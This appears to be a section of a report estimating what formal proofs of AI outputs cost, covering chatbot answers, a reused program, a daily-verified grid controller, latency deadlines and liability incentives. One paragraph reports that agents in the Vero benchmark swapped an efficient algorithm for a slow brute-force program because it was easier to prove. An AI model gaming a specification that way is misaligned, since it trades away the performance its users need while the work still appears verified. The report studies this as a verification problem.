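A battery command is much simpler than a kernel, so its proof should cost much less, but the historical figures don't reliably show how much less. Proving an output as complex as 10 lines of C would cost $4,000 at a constant price per line, but $4.60 if effort grows with the square of size, which is the rule of thumb in the same blog post. Because these estimates differ by a factor of 870, the three cases below start from 2026 prices for AI instead. They value skilled labour at $100 an hour. Where nobody has published a figure, the low and high values are guesses.

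### 100,000 answers a month

Buliani and colleagues describe a service that gives 100,000 answers a month, each about 200 tokens long. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists six Chinese models priced at $0.149 to $1.791 per million input tokens and $0.299 to $5.373 per million output tokens. If the model also reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and questions for each answer, a month of answers costs between $21 and $287 at those prices.

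The service could check its answers against fixed rules and send those that fail to human reviewers, at 80 cents each.

| Monthly cost with fixed rules | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | $21 | $287 |
| Running the checks | $14 (one policy) | $136 (ten policies) |
| Maintaining the rules | $800 (8 hours) | $8,000 (80 hours) |
| Reviewing answers the check does not approve | $4,000 (5 percent) | $71,500 (89.4 percent) |
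| Total | $4,800 | $79,900 |

The acceptance rate affects the totals most, because reviewing unapproved answers accounts for over 80 percent of both. The high total is about the cost of having people review every answer. The 89.4 percent comes from the test of Amazon's service, while the 5 percent is a guess for a service that chooses its answers from a short menu. Buliani and colleagues mention that rewriting a rejected answer means running the model twice, but even rewriting all of them would add at most $287.

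Now suppose the service needs a separate proof for each answer, at $1 each, which is close to CoCo-Prover's cost for short programs. If every search succeeds and nobody reuses an answer, the bill is $100,000 a month. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Each answer serves ten customers | $10,000 |
| A proof costs 25 cents | $25,000 |
| Half of all attempts succeed | $200,000 |
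| A proof costs $4.50 | $450,000 |
| Each answer needs a 15-minute specification review | $2.6 million |

Yao and colleagues spent 25 cents on the average solved CLEVER task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An AlgoVeri proof with GPT-5.6-Terra would cost roughly $4.50 if every failure used its full budget. The low estimate of $2,500 a month combines the 25-cent search with tenfold reuse. The high estimate of $2.95 million a month combines the $4.50 search with a specification review, which accounts for 85 percent of the total. Specification work is therefore the largest cost if each answer needs its own specification, but the search price and reuse matter most if all the answers share one.

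At $1, a proof also costs more than human review, which takes 72 seconds per answer, but it gives much stronger evidence that the answer meets the formal rule.

Sharing parts of proofs could change that. Yao and colleagues consider K statements whose proofs all rely on a common fact. If proving the fact costs h and finishing each proof costs d, the total is K(h + d) when the fact is proved separately for each statement and h + Kd when it is proved once. Suppose 90 cents of each $1 proof goes on a fact that all 100,000 answers need. Proving it once cuts the bill from $100,000 to about $10,000. When Yao and colleagues removed the part of CoCo-Prover that proposes helper lemmas, it cost 42 percent more and solved three fewer tasks in a test of 30.

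A $1 proof costs between 350 and 4,800 times as much as the answer it covers, while a check against one policy costs at most two-thirds as much as the answer. Bhati's "verification tax" is a ratio of this kind. Bhati warns against simply minimising it, because skipping checks would also lower it. The ratio also rises when answers get cheaper to generate, even if proofs cost the same.

### A program that runs a million times

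In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 90 minutes to write and prove each of the 43 libraries that CoCo-Prover later attempted. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 27, at $106 per completed library, including spending on failed attempts. At medium effort it cost a third as much in total but completed only two, or $464 per completed library. These figures are approximate because Ye and colleagues had to estimate the cost of many runs that hit the time limit.

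A library has 63 specifications on average, and someone has to review them.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the program and its proofs | $106 | $464 |
| Review of 63 specifications | $525 (5 minutes each) | $6,300 (an hour each) |
| Changes that require all the work again | None | Four |
| Total | $631 | $33,820 |
| Cost per run, over a million runs | 0.06 cents | 3.4 cents |

In this case, the cost per run depends most on how often the program is reused, since a program that ran only once would cost the whole $631 or $33,820. Specification review is the next largest factor, at 83 to 93 percent of the total. Halving the search price would save less than 9 percent.

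Cutting the time for review would be risky. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was faulty. The agents exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 libraries, including some that had already passed human review. For example, one specification required a decoder to treat the character "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=", so no program could satisfy both. The method finds only specifications that contradict one another, that no program can meet, or that the reference program fails. It would miss a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behaviour.

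An average price also doesn't help an owner whose program is hard to verify. GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 63 percent of the libraries, and there were ten libraries that no configuration completed. For those ten, p was zero, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have failed too.

Agents can also make a proof easier by writing a slower program, which a specification that covers only the answer would allow. One library assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but intricate. Three of the four configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, which is correct and much easier to prove. With 12 workers and 12 jobs, there are 479 million assignments, so one run takes eight minutes at a microsecond per assignment. A million runs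 at 5 cents per processor-hour would cost about $6,700, over ten times the low estimate for the proof and review.

### A grid controller proved again every day

The controller that issues one command a second sends about 31.5 million commands a year. With a new proof every day, each proof covers 86,400 of them.

Some neural controllers take little computation to verify. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports that verifying a group of 50 vehicles took 1,108 seconds, which would cost about $1 on a computer rented at $3 an hour. Reusing certificates when adding to an already verified group cut the verification time from 236 seconds to 61. The low estimate below assumes a grid controller is as easy to verify as the 50 vehicles. The high estimate uses the $464 from *Vero*.

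| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| World model and specification, spread over five years | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Daily proofs | $365 | $169,000 |
| Staff time to update the model | $9,000 (15 minutes a day) | $584,000 (16 hours a day) |
| Days on the backup controller | $40,000 (4 days at $10,000) | $1,800,000 (36 days at $50,000) |
| Total | $249,000 | $4.6 million |
| Cost per command | 0.8 cents | 14 cents |

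The daily proofs are the smallest item in both columns, and halving their price would save less than 2 percent. The world model and specification cost the most, followed by the days on which no proof succeeds. If the proof were renewed every hour at $464, the proofs would cost $4.1 million a year and become the largest item.

The estimate also assumes that a proof is possible. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) notes that formal verification needs significantly more computation as the power system grows, so the researchers tested medium-sized networks on samples instead. For a national grid, the daily proof might cost far more than $464, or no method might finish within a day.

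### Deadlines

The table compares times from the earlier systems and experiments with a decision due in 20 milliseconds.

| Method | Time | Compared with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar rule | 10 microseconds | 2,000 times faster |
| Simulating plans for seven robots | Up to 2 milliseconds | At least 10 times faster |
| Amazon's check of a written answer | 5–15 seconds | 250–750 times too slow |
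| VERITAS, average proof search | 187 seconds | 9,350 times too slow |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Rust systems code | 7.2 minutes | 21,600 times too slow |

VERITAS's proof search would have to double in speed more than thirteen times to meet this deadline. Large proofs are even further from meeting it, since GPT-5.5 needed up to 45 minutes for 25 of the 27 libraries it completed.

The operator could instead find proofs overnight and look them up the next day. This works if a few measurements describe the situation. Six measurements, each divided into ten ranges, give a million combinations, and proving a command for each at $1 would cost $1 million. Ten measurements give 10 billion combinations, which would cost $10 billion. The operator would do better to prove a general rule or a gate.

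Longer deadlines can still be too short for an exact method. When wildfire risk is high, grid operators have less than a day to decide which power lines to switch off. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg et al., 2025) reports that finding the best choice takes more than 15 hours on a 118-node test network, even with simplified physics. Chevalier and colleagues trained a neural network to choose quickly, then searched for conditions in which its choices would cut off the most demand.

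Their search gives a lower bound on the worst case. If it finds conditions in which the network's choices cut off 80 megawatts, the worst case is at least 80 but might be 300. A safety proof needs an upper bound, so an operator should not count a fast search for failures as a fast proof.

### Where the seL4 price is too low and too high

The naive price estimate of 0.35 cents is far too low for outputs that nobody reuses. A $1 proof costs almost 300 times that, and the proof plus a 15-minute specification review costs about 7,500 times that.

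The price per line from seL4 is too high for a small gate that an AI proves once. At $400 per line, proving PocketFlow's 100 lines would cost $40,000. If cost instead grows with the square of the number of lines, the estimate is still $460. Moon and Varshney's most expensive run, in which the AI wrote both the specification and the proof, cost about $85.

AI's advantage on other small programs is less certain. GPT-5.5's *Vero* programs had a median of 65 lines, which would cost $26,000 at the constant price per line but only $194 under the square rule. The $106 that Ye and colleagues report is more than 99 percent below the first estimate but less than 50 percent below the second. The comparison is even less exact because the programs are in Lean rather than C.

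The historical figures can also mislead if proof is counted only as an addition to people's other work, because it can replace some of that work. The project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* recorded 2,087 sets of changes in 37 days, about 56 a day. An hour's human review of each would have required seven full-time reviewers and cost about $209,000. The proof checker made most of that review unnecessary, so one person could concentrate on the theorem statements and the design, where the errors were. The paper limits this argument to cases where generation is fast, cheap and fallible. A team that already writes reliable code would save less.

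### Proof prices against the volume of AI output

According to Ammann, AI agents can now write more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, but the ability to check that code has not kept up. A drop in the cost of proofs will close this gap only if it outpaces the growth in output.

Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's interfaces for its own models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. If the number of outputs that need proofs grew at the same rate, the price of a proof would have to fall by 78 percent a year to keep total spending level.

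Token counts may exaggerate the growth in outputs, because agents process more tokens per task than chatbots do. The number of people using the Gemini app grew by only 54 percent over the same year. If demand for proofs grew at that rate, a 35 percent fall in price would offset the growth.

There seems to be no published record of the price of the same proofs over time. The closest comparison uses the *Vero* libraries with their reference programs supplied. Ye and colleagues spent $119 per completed library with GPT-5.5. CoCo-Prover later completed 26 of the 43 libraries with Gemini-3.5-Flash and a limit of $60 each, so it spent at most about $99 per completed library, including failed attempts. This comparison can't show how fast prices are falling, because CoCo-Prover's actual spending could be much lower and the time limits also differed.

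Token prices suggest a much faster fall. If Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs a thirtieth as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, could find the same proofs with the same number of tokens, the price of those proofs would have fallen by 97 percent, easily outpacing Google's growth. Nobody has published a test of this. Search prices may well be falling fast enough, but the evidence doesn't yet establish it.

At this volume, reviewing specifications would take many people even if the proofs cost nothing. If Google's interfaces produce one answer for every 20,000 tokens they process, they produce 1.6 million answers a minute. If one answer in a thousand needs its own 15-minute specification review, 24,000 people would have to be reviewing at any given moment. A year of growth at the recent rate would raise that to about 110,000.

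Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this kind of human limit will become the main constraint on the economy. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, but the time and experience of human checkers limit how far the cost of verifying that work can fall. Proof checkers weaken the argument where a formal specification exists, since nobody has to read the proof. The argument still applies to the specifications themselves, unless one specification can cover many outputs.

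### Who pays if rivals skip the proofs

A company that pays for proofs competes with companies that don't. Suppose two rivals each run the service and give 100,000 answers a month, and proving each answer for $1 would prevent all serious harm. Without proofs, one answer in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage, so each company's answers cause $500,000 of damage a month. Society gains if each company spends $100,000 a month on proofs.

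If courts make the companies pay for only a tenth of the damage, each company expects to lose $50,000 a month and saves money by skipping the proofs. Customers and bystanders bear the other $450,000. The companies have a financial reason to buy proofs only if they must pay for more than a fifth of the damage. Catalini and colleagues describe the general problem, in which unverified AI becomes the rational choice for each firm while society bears the risk.

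They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause, and public funding for verification infrastructure. Public funding can reduce the shared costs in G. For example, work on ARIA's tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, so British taxpayers have already paid for part of what a company would need. Ammann also wants proofs to carry over between organisations, so that a regulator could accept a supplier's proof and one team could build on another's verified component. But a subsidy for tools doesn't cover a scan of each patient or a review of each new specification, so the company or its customers would still have to pay for those.

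Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company with $10 million in assets can lose no more than $10 million, whether it causes $10 million of damage or $1 billion. Unless the law also requires insurance or a proof before deployment, the company has little financial reason to prevent the other $990 million of damage, and the people it harms would bear that loss.
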